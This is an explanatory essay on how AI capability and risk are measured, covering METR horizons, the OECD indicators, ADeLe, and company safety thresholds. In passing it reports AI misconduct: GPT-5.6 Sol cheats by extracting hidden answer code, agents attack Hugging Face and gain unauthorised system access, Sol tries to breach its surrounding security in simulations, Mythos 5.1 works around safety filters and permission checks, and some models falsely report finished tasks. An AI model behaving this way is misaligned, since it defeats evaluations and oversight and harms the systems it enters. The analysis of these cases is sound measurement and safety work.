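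METR's November update included work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer horizons on tasks with checkable answers therefore do not guarantee success at such work.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

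| Cheating counts as | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Neither, with the attempt left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | |

All three figures come from the same set of attempts, so the differences between them are no reason to doubt that capability is a quantity. A person's measured height also depends on whether they are wearing shoes, and height is still a quantity. The differences show that "completing a task" needs a definition before anyone can calculate a horizon. A further problem with the 71-hour figure is that leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

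The definition can also affect the ranking. At 11.3 hours, Sol is slightly behind Opus 4.6, and at 270 hours it is far ahead. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models at software and research.

People with different purposes could reasonably choose different rules for scoring cheating. A company that wants a model to do a job as instructed should count it as failure. A security team that wants to know what the model could do by any means has reason to count some of it as success, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test also takes skill.

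## AI capability scales with described levels

Epoch's points and METR's minutes both place AI models on a numerical scale. Another approach is to describe several levels of a capability in words and judge which description a system fits. This is a classification, as Binet said his intelligence scale was. The levels have an order, but they don't have to be equally far apart.

### The OECD's nine scales

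In June 2025 the OECD published trial versions of nine AI Capability Indicators. Each covers one area of human ability and has five levels. Level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 describes a system that can do everything people can do in that area. The OECD also drafted an indicator for consciousness but left it out of the release.

The ratings below come from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*:

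| Ability | Level | What the next level would require |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Interpreting context appropriately in every medium |
| Social interaction | 2 | Reading body language and inferring intentions |
| Problem solving | 2 | Reliably solving problems described in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | Adapting work to its context |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Evaluating its own knowledge of unfamiliar subjects |
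| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Learning step by step from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Improving through feedback |
| Manipulation of objects | 2 | Picking out objects in cluttered places |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Carrying out tasks with several steps, alongside people |

These ratings describe the best systems of November 2024, so they predate GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, reasoning models such as o3 would not be covered until the next edition, planned for early 2026.

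The OECD worked on the scales for five years with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. Another 25 researchers reviewed the scales. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, each scale would ideally rest on tests that both people and AI systems can take. For many abilities no such tests exist, so the experts also used competitions, analyses of particular systems and their own judgment.

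The evidence is much better for some abilities than for others. For vision, the experts rated 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5. For creativity, they had no comprehensive benchmark and relied on examples.

Every rating in the table is 2 or 3. The OECD acknowledges that this bunching is an indirect result of the scales' design, which puts past achievements at the bottom of each scale and unsolved problems at the top. The ratings therefore don't mean that AI was about halfway to human ability.

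The ratings in the table come from different AI systems. The creativity rating is for AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself board games. The problem-solving rating is for older programs that follow explicit rules, for example to plan deliveries. The 3 for language comes from language models, which were rated only 2 for creativity and 1 for problem solving.

### Five levels of creativity

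Each level of the OECD creativity scale introduces a new requirement:

| Level | New requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Value: the work is useful, though it imitates what people already make | Adapting a recipe by replacing an ingredient |
| 2 | Novelty: the work differs from what the system learned from | Painting a current head of state in the style of the Dutch masters |
| 3 | Surprise: the work departs from what people expect | Winning a video game with an unexpected strategy |
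| 4 | Adaptation: the system refines the work until it suits the occasion | Writing a wedding speech that is funny, personal and appropriate |
| 5 | Intention: the system decides what to create, and when, for reasons of its own | Writing an autobiography that becomes an international bestseller |

The first three requirements concern the finished work. Level 4 also concerns how the system produces the work, and level 5 concerns why it does so. There is no obvious unit for comparing what surprise adds to a novel painting with what intention adds to a good speech. The OECD writes that its levels are "marked by clear qualitative differences, not just gradual improvements in performance". If the steps do differ in kind, the scale describes what Michell calls a heterogeneous order, though the OECD does not use that term.

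Inclusion explains only part of that order. Work at level 3 must be valuable, novel and surprising, so by definition it meets the requirements of levels 1 and 2. Level 4 is meant to match the creativity of the general population, which does not include everything at level 3. A wedding speech can suit the occasion without surprising anyone, and most people could never have found the strategies of AlphaZero, which cannot write a speech. The experts put level 4 above level 3 because they consider it harder for AI.

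Other scales depend more on differences in amount. On the manipulation scale, a robot at level 2 can handle "low to moderate clutter", one at level 3 moderate clutter, and one at level 4 significant clutter. These could be degrees of a quantity that nobody has yet tried to measure, such as the number of objects in the way. The descriptions also overlap, because a moderately cluttered table fits both level 2 and level 3.

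### Deciding which level a system has reached

A system often meets only part of a level's description, so the experts need a rule for such cases. The OECD's overview requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, while its chapter on method says a rating means that AI can reliably do everything up to that level.

In 2024, language models matched most of the description of level 3, but they reasoned poorly, made up facts and could not learn while in use. The experts placed them on the border between levels 2 and 3 and gave them a language rating of 3. Under the stricter rule, the rating would have stayed at 2.

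Requiring "most aspects" also has the same weakness as counting tasks on the scale of functional independence. If the experts had split reasoning into several aspects, language models would have failed more of them and might have dropped a level without changing.

Two systems at the same level can be very different. GPT-4o, a language model, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, are both at level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o has better social memory and solves social problems better, but AIBO has a body and a basic identity. Neither has everything the other has, so by Michell's rule they are unranked. The shared level means both fit the same broad description, not that they are equally sociable.

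Some systems meet part of a higher level while failing a lower one, and a single number cannot show both. The OECD notes that language models could take in problems stated in everyday language, which is level 3 on the problem-solving scale, but that the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1.

Experts can also disagree about the same system. José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen, who wrote the metacognition scale, put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3, while the overview gives the best language models a 2. The scales are also inconsistent about when AI will stop making things up. Critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale, but on the knowledge scale the problem isn't solved until level 5. The OECD says it may need to harmonise the scales, and expects many researchers to dispute its ratings.

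Someone who wants to know whether a system can do a particular job can avoid some of these problems by checking each ability separately. If the job needs level 3 in vision and level 2 in manipulation, they can check whether the system reaches both. *The OECD AI exposure measure* uses the indicators to build an "AI Capability Gap index" for occupations. It finds the smallest gaps in routine and administrative work, and the largest in work that requires judgment and responsibility. Building any such single figure requires deciding how much a shortfall in language counts relative to one in manipulation. The order of the levels does not determine those weights, just as it does not justify averaging the levels.

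### Rating the task instead of the system

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", applies described levels to individual questions. Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. A language model follows written rubrics to give each question a level from 0 to 5 or above on each of 18 scales. Eleven scales are for abilities such as logical reasoning or verbal comprehension, and five are for areas of knowledge (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*). The other two are for how unusual the question is and for its "volume", which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to answer it.

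For example, a long contract with one relevant sentence might demand a lot of attention but almost no arithmetic, while a short puzzle about prime numbers might demand a lot of arithmetic but little attention. The language model that assigns the levels is given the question and the scoring rules but not the answers of the AI models under test. As in the Lexile programme, a question's difficulty therefore does not depend on those answers.

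Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 63 tasks and 15 language models. They gave each model 18 scores. Each score is roughly the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. This resembles METR's 50% horizon, but with a separate score for each kind of demand.

They also predicted whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. Predictions based on the 18 levels were better than those from systems that worked directly from the question's text, and the advantage was greatest for tasks and benchmarks that the predictors had not seen. This is strong evidence that the descriptions capture some of what makes questions hard for AI.

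As with the Epoch index, however, good predictions are not evidence that the steps between levels are equal, because relabelled levels could give the same predictions. Romero and colleagues nevertheless describe ADeLe's levels as a ratio scale in Stevens's sense, with a true zero and consistent differences. Accurate predictions cannot support this much stronger claim, which would make level 4 twice as demanding as level 2.

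### Levels based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues want a level on one scale to be comparable with the same level on another. They propose to define the level of a question by how rare success would be if everyone in the world tried it:

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of people who would answer correctly and B is a number called the base. If B is 10, questions that 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent of people could answer are at levels 1, 2 and 3.

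Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so the researchers ask a language model to estimate p from the results of a smaller group. One PISA question gives a formula that relates the length of a man's paces to the number he takes per minute, then asks how fast a man named Bernard walks. Of the 15-year-olds tested, 19 per cent answered correctly. The language model has to adjust this figure for differences in age, schooling and health, and for how much people forget after they leave school. The question would be at level 1 if the model estimated that 10 per cent of the world could answer it, and at level 1.3 if the estimate were 5 per cent.

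The researchers tested this kind of adjustment on groups whose results they already knew. They gave five language models the results of a subgroup, such as younger people, and had the models predict the results of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming the subgroup was typical gave an error of about 7 points.

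The method did worse on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. The average errors were 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated with the actual results at about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so the language models seem to have made the predictions worse. This is a concern because TIMSS covers many countries, so it is closer to the task of estimating results for the whole world.

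Even perfect estimates would not show that the steps in a capability are equal. The formula makes them equal by counting every tenfold fall in the number of people who succeed as one step. The same formula can be applied to height, which we know is a quantity. Suppose men's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7. If a man's level rose by one with every tenfold fall in the number of men taller than him, the equally spaced heights of 175, 182, 189 and 196 centimetres would be at the unequally spaced levels of 0.3, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.9.

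The levels would also change if the population did. If every country taught the algebra in Bernard's question, more people would answer it correctly and its level would fall, even though the question would require the same skills. Romero and colleagues point out that the world's population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, which makes "human level" easier for AI to reach.

They defend their choice by comparing it to using the average human foot as a unit of length. The foot works as a unit because it has a length, but the share of people who can answer a question is an amount of people, not of reasoning or knowledge, just as a mental age is an amount of time.

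The proposal does produce an informative result about ADeLe. The researchers estimated how many times rarer success becomes with each additional level, using only questions for which the scale in question had the highest level of demand:

| Scale | Estimated base |
|---|---|
| Volume | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Comprehension; spatial reasoning | About 1 |

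ADeLe's original rule of thumb was a base of 10 on every scale, but the estimates suggest that one more level of attention makes success 17 times rarer and one more level of knowledge only 5 times rarer. This difference matters when comparing a model's scores across the original scales.

Within each scale, however, the researchers fitted a straight line to the averages for each level. This gives every step the same base, even if the steps from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 differ. A base of about 1 means that questions at higher levels are no harder for people, which is a separate problem that changing the unit cannot correct. Romero and colleagues suggest moving some of those levels down and finding harder questions for the top of the scale.

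A level based on rarity can still be useful if people read it literally. "About one person in a hundred could answer this" is easy to understand and lets people compare an AI model with humans without knowing anything about benchmarks.

### Estimating which skills a model has

Michell advised listing what a person knows and can do instead of reporting a total score. Carers can make such a list by watching whether a resident can do things like get dressed. The skills behind an AI model's answers are harder to observe, because a model can answer correctly by chance or make a mistake despite having the skill. Cognitive diagnosis models are statistical models that estimate these skills from right and wrong answers.

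Researchers start with a table of the skills that each question requires. They then choose how the skills combine. Jo and Wilson describe two rules. Under the first, a model needs every skill listed for the question. Under the second, any one of them is enough, as when someone can work out 4 × 6 either by multiplying or by adding 6 four times. The chance of a correct answer is

- 1 − s if the model has the skills it needs, where s is the chance of a slip
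- g if it does not, where g is the chance of guessing correctly

Suppose that s is 10 per cent and g is 20 per cent, and that a model is equally likely to have or lack the skills for a certain kind of question. One correct answer raises the probability that it has them to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. If it answers four out of five such questions correctly, the probability is 98 per cent.

The result is a list, such as "can add, can subtract, cannot multiply". We can rank these lists by inclusion, as Michell ranks the residents of a care home. Three skills allow eight different lists, which form 28 pairs. In 19 of the pairs, one list includes every skill in the other, and the other 9 pairs cannot be ranked. If each skill required the one before it, only four lists would be possible and all of them could be ranked. Jo and Wilson describe a related kind of model that includes such prerequisites.

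A list of skills could help explain GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on METR's tasks. If the tasks it always fails all require a skill it also lacks elsewhere, that would support the view that its abilities differ in kind.

However, the method depends on the table of skills, and experts may disagree about what a question requires. A model may also solve a problem in a way that nobody expected. The simplest versions treat each skill as something a model either has or lacks, which doesn't suit a model that can add fractions in one format but not in another. Researchers could replace "adding fractions" with two more specific skills, but each extra skill doubles the number of possible lists, and 18 skills give 262,144.

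### Coarse levels and small samples

Described levels can hide real progress. Suppose a system has to succeed on 80 per cent of a level's tasks to reach that level. A system that improves from 50 to 79 per cent stays where it was, though a further gain of two points would move it up. Half of the applications in the OECD's sample were at level 2. A factory choosing between two vision systems at that level would learn little from their shared rating and would need their error rates on its own products.

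Scoring each ability separately also requires more data than computing one overall score. If a model answers about half of 1,000 questions correctly, the margin of error on its success rate is about 3 percentage points. If the questions are divided equally among 18 abilities, each ability has about 56 questions, and the margin rises to 13 points. A difference of 10 points between two models would be clear in the overall score but could easily be due to chance in any one ability.

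ADeLe avoids part of this problem because each question has a level on all 18 scales and can provide evidence about several abilities at once. But Romero and colleagues had to leave out many questions to study one scale at a time. On the scale for understanding other people's minds, higher levels appeared easier than lower ones, probably because levels 3 and 4 had too few questions.

An evaluator can reduce these problems by reporting exceptions and success rates along with the level. For a hospital that wants to summarise patients' records, "level 3 in language" would have been a poor guide to the models of 2024. If the evaluator had added that the models sometimes make up facts, the hospital would have known to check every summary, and it could have estimated how much checking to expect from a count of the errors in a few hundred summaries.

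## AI safety thresholds and ratings

AI companies also use described levels of dangerous capability to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model that reaches a high enough level may face restrictions even before its release. Companies also publish overall risk ratings, such as "low", which depend on a model's behaviour and safeguards as well as its capabilities.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

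OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for three capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector".

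In cybersecurity, a High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and exploit them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

| Level | What OpenAI requires in cybersecurity |
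|---|---|
| High | Strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Safeguards during development as well, and no further development until OpenAI has specified what they must be |

By these definitions, High mostly means more of the attacks that people already carry out, while Critical means attacks without precedent. The two have no obvious common unit, so the levels may form a heterogeneous order, though OpenAI does not use that term. However, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High models as able to exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to help with complex intrusions. By that description, part of what makes a model Critical is doing the same things in more systems and with less human help.

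Critical ranks above High mostly because the abilities that qualify a model for Critical include those that qualify it for High. A model that can break into hardened systems by itself can presumably break into less protected ones, which is enough for High. But two Critical models may be hard to rank against each other, because one might be better at finding flaws and the other at planning new kinds of attack.

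### GPT-6 Astra at Critical

OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI began monitoring all work in which Astra uses tools, and estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computation as that work.

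On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also took control of a computer through a hardened browser and gained full privileges on a hardened operating system.

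The expert assessments are closer than the benchmark scores to the definition of Critical, but they cover one browser and one operating system. The first condition requires "many" systems, so OpenAI still had to use its judgment.

OpenAI slowed Astra's development. It paused some training for two weeks, partly because its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and then continued with smaller runs under stricter controls. By September it considered the safeguards sufficient to release Astra, with access to its most advanced cyber capabilities limited at first to a group of testers.

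### Claude Opus 5.5 between CB-1 and CB-2

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on the model's tests and safeguards, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain known kinds of weapon and use them, with potentially catastrophic results. A CB-2 model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new kinds, so a well-resourced team would no longer have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

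CB-1 and CB-2 differ in both the kind of weapon and the people who get help. A model that meets CB-2 does not automatically meet CB-1, because it could give specialists valuable advice that a beginner couldn't follow. The order therefore has to come from something else, such as how hard the help is to provide or how much damage it could lead to.

CB-1 triggers several protections, including automatic filters on conversations, limits on who can be exempt from them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident about whether a model meets CB-1, so it applies these protections as a precaution.

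Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 performed much like the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had disqualified that model from CB-2. A rule for deciding whether a model can replace a specialist should not average results across skills, because averaging lets strengths make up for such weaknesses. If the specialist's work takes five skills and a model lacks one, it cannot replace the specialist, however well it does on the other four.

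Models at the same level can have different safeguards. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8's protections for Opus 5 but gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

### What a threshold rule needs

A rule such as "if a model is High or above, add safeguards before release" needs ordered classes, but not distances between them. The rule triggers the same safeguards for the same models whether we number High and Critical 1 and 2 or 1 and 50. It also doesn't need levels that lead to no action. OpenAI's framework originally included Low and Medium, but the company dropped them in 2025 because they had not affected its decisions.

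Some thresholds refer to quantities. For example, one sign that a model is Critical at speeding up AI research is that it produces a generation's worth of improvement (OpenAI's example is the improvement from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up the pace for several months. The time is a quantity, but somebody also has to judge whether the new improvement is equivalent to the old one. This means comparing differences in capability, and if they are of different kinds, the comparison has no exact answer.

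An order is also enough to apply some rules for decisions under uncertainty. In August, OpenAI began to treat Astra as Critical because it could not rule that level out, and it did not need to know how much more dangerous Critical is than High. But a company needs quantities to decide how unlikely a level must be before ignoring it. Suppose a model has probability p of being Critical, and safeguards that cost c would prevent harm h if it is. The safeguards are worth having if p × h > c. If the harm is 1,000 times the cost, they are worth having when p is above 0.1 per cent.

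The levels do not show that the risk doubled between Sol and Astra, or which model is more dangerous overall. A model can be more capable of an attack than another and still be less inclined to attempt one. In one of OpenAI's simulations, which ran both models on very hard tasks without cyber safeguards, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. One company's simulation is limited evidence of how the models behave elsewhere.

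### Averaging safety levels and grades

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, describes the removal of the Low and Medium levels as a loss. It treats the four old levels as a scale from 0.0, for no danger, to 4.0, for a model that nobody should train further. Decimals are useful for placing one model between two others. If High is 3 and Critical is 4, a score of 3.5 can simply mean that a model is above High but below Critical, not that it is halfway between them.

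Averages need more than this. Suppose two models have the following levels in OpenAI's three areas:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Low | Medium |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium |
| AI research | Critical | High |
| Average with Low = 1, Medium = 2, High = 3, Critical = 4 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Average with below High = 0, High = 1, Critical = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

B appears more dangerous than A under the old levels but less dangerous under the new ones, although neither model has changed. OpenAI avoids this problem by choosing safeguards for each area separately.

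Letter grades for companies have a further weakness. Imagine an index that grades two companies on testing and openness, then averages the grades with A = 4, B = 3 and C = 2:

| | Testing | Openness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | A | C | 3.0 |
| Company Y | C | B | 2.5 |

X would stay ahead under any relabelling that kept the grades in order and treated the two subjects alike, because X has an A and a C while Y has a B and a C.

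But a B in openness may not represent the same achievement as a B in testing. Moving from C to B in openness might require a company to publish all its test results, while moving from C to A in testing might require only one more outside reviewer. If we count a B in openness as 6 instead of 3, and an A in openness as 7, the grades in each subject keep their order, but Y now averages 4 and X still averages 3.

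If the grades in each subject can be renumbered separately, in any way that keeps their order, a company is certain to stay ahead of a rival on average only if it does at least as well in every subject and better in at least one. Otherwise, their ranking depends on how the index compares a step in one subject with a step in another.

### From "very low" to "low" risk

Anthropic also rates the overall risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that do not behave as their developers intend. It rated this risk "very low" for Opus 5 in July 2026 but "low" for Opus 5.5 in September.

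Anthropic had already raised the rating before it released Opus 5.5. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, explains that the company had become more uncertain because of "recent incident disclosures" about cyber evaluations. Opus 5.5's behaviour was not the reason. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it got the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which consists of thousands of simulated situations.

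Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes four incidents in which models were running without cyber safeguards. In three, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in test setup gave them internet access. In the fourth, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the Institute's test when it published its August risk report, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on that report.

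The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised the rating even though it thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". The article attributes the increase to uncertainty, not new evidence. But the incidents were themselves evidence, because they gave Anthropic a reason to trust its earlier assessments less.

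A calculation with invented figures shows how this can raise the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.01 per cent if Anthropic's tests are reliable and 1 per cent if they miss something important. If the company is 99 per cent confident in the tests, the overall chance is about 0.02 per cent. If its confidence falls to 90 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 0.11 per cent, even though the models have not changed.

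*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the behavioural tests behind an earlier "very low" rating may not measure what Anthropic wants to know. Models may recognise that they are being tested, and the models that judge their behaviour may be too similar to the ones being judged. If so, Opus 5.5's record audit scores are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

Each label covers a range of risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's risk as "very low" but higher than previous Sonnet models' risk. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a similar comparison between Opus 5 and models released before Mythos Preview.

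"Very low" and "low" therefore give the order of two probabilities of catastrophe but not the size of the difference between them, even though that difference has a size. If "very low" meant below 1 in 10,000 and "low" meant from there to 1 in 100, the change of label could reflect a tiny increase or one of more than a hundredfold.

### Too much or too little of a propensity

All else being equal, a model that is better at attacking computers is more dangerous. Many behavioural tendencies do not work this way. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call these tendencies propensities in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* and argue that a model can fail by having too much or too little of one.

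One question offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average, these options are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A model that is too risk-averse would take the first, and a reckless one would take the third.

The researchers give each task an "ideal band" for the propensity θ, with a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. The chance of success is

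P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ)),

where σ is the same curve as in the Epoch index, a controls its steepness and A makes success certain in the middle of the band. The first σ falls towards 0 if the propensity is too low, and the second does so if it is too high. At either limit, the chance of success is about 50 per cent. If a task has no upper limit, the second σ becomes 1 and the equation reduces to the usual one for a capability, where more is never worse.

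The band depends on the task. A model that slightly prefers red chooses wrongly between a red pot containing $100 and a blue pot containing $101. If the blue pot contains $200, a model can prefer red much more strongly and still choose correctly.

The researchers tested four propensities, including risk aversion and willingness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. They pushed six families of language models in both directions on each propensity, using easy questions so that failures would reflect the models' tendencies more than their abilities. Propensities estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on new tasks, and adding measures of capability improved the predictions.

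Even if we can rank models from least to most averse to risk, that does not rank them from best to worst. On a given task, we can rank two models that are both too cautious, because the one closer to the band does better. But to rank a model that is too cautious against a reckless one, we have to compare different kinds of failure. Counting which model fails more often would treat the failures as equal, but in the example the cautious choice gives up $5 on average and the reckless one gives up $10.

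Anthropic's results include similar trade-offs. Mythos 5.1 answered factual questions more often than Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. In tests without the usual additional safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate or dual-use security work more often than the other models, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A model that refused every request would help neither attackers nor people trying to repair security flaws.

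### Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1

Two models can also fail in different ways. Anthropic's audit found the following differences:

| Failure | Less common in |
|---|---|
| Cooperating with misuse | Opus 5 |
| Accepting claims of authorisation that it cannot check | Opus 5 |
| Ignoring explicit constraints | Mythos 5.1 |
| Inventing inputs that nobody provided | Mythos 5.1 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | Mythos 5.1 |

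Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 each do better than the other on at least one row, so under the rule Michell applies to people, neither ranks above the other. The same is true of AI models that are best at different tasks. Anthropic nevertheless describes Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse overall than Opus 5, a judgment that depends on how much each failure counts.

Different users could reasonably choose different weights. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has to worry about strangers who lie about who they are, which favours Opus 5. Engineers who leave a model working overnight may care more about whether it follows their instructions and reports its progress honestly, which favours Mythos 5.1.

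### Probability and expected harm

Someone could reply that risk is a quantity even if safety levels are not. Expected harm is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, added up over all of them. A 2 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths is an expected 20 deaths, twice as many as a 1 per cent chance. So it makes sense to say that the risk of a single kind of harm has doubled.

The probabilities are hard to find. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety filters and permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses. To calculate expected harm from this rate, Anthropic would also need to know how many responses the model will produce and how much damage each case does.

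OpenAI defines Critical capabilities as ones with "no ready precedent", so there are no past catastrophes to count when estimating their risk. A probability for such an event measures how strongly a person expects it given the available evidence, and two careful people could give figures that differ by a factor of ten.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) expresses its claims about expected harm in words. For example, it calls undetected misalignment that is severe and pervasive "very unlikely", and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. If these phrases mean 1 and 60 per cent, the chance of catastrophe by this route is at most 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4 per cent. If they mean 5 and 55 per cent, it is at most 2.25 per cent, more than five times as high. The words alone show only that the catastrophe is no more likely than the misalignment that would cause it.

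Combining unlike harms requires an exchange rate. OpenAI's definition of severe harm avoids one, because either enough deaths and injuries or enough economic damage will do. But suppose we want to compare the total expected harm from two models over a year:

| | Expected deaths | Expected damage | Total at $5 million per death | Total at $20 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
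| Model B | 20 | $1.8 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.2 billion |

B is worse than A at rates below $10 million per death, and the order reverses above that. Even with more accurate probabilities, we would not know which rate to use.

Decision theorists can derive a rate from a person's choices between gambles. If an official is indifferent between losing $1 billion for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths, she treats the deaths as ten times as bad as the loss, or $10 million per death.

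This method assumes that the official can compare any two gambles, that her choices are consistent, and that no harm is infinitely worse than another. The last assumption is similar to the Archimedean condition for quantities, and someone who would not accept any risk to life for any amount of money violates it. Even if the official satisfies all three assumptions, the rate measures her preferences, and her colleague's rate may be different.

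An evaluator who does not want to choose a rate can report expected deaths and expected damage separately. This leaves A and B unranked, because each is lower on one of the two, but it shows a regulator that choosing B over A would mean 80 fewer expected deaths and $800 million more in expected damage.
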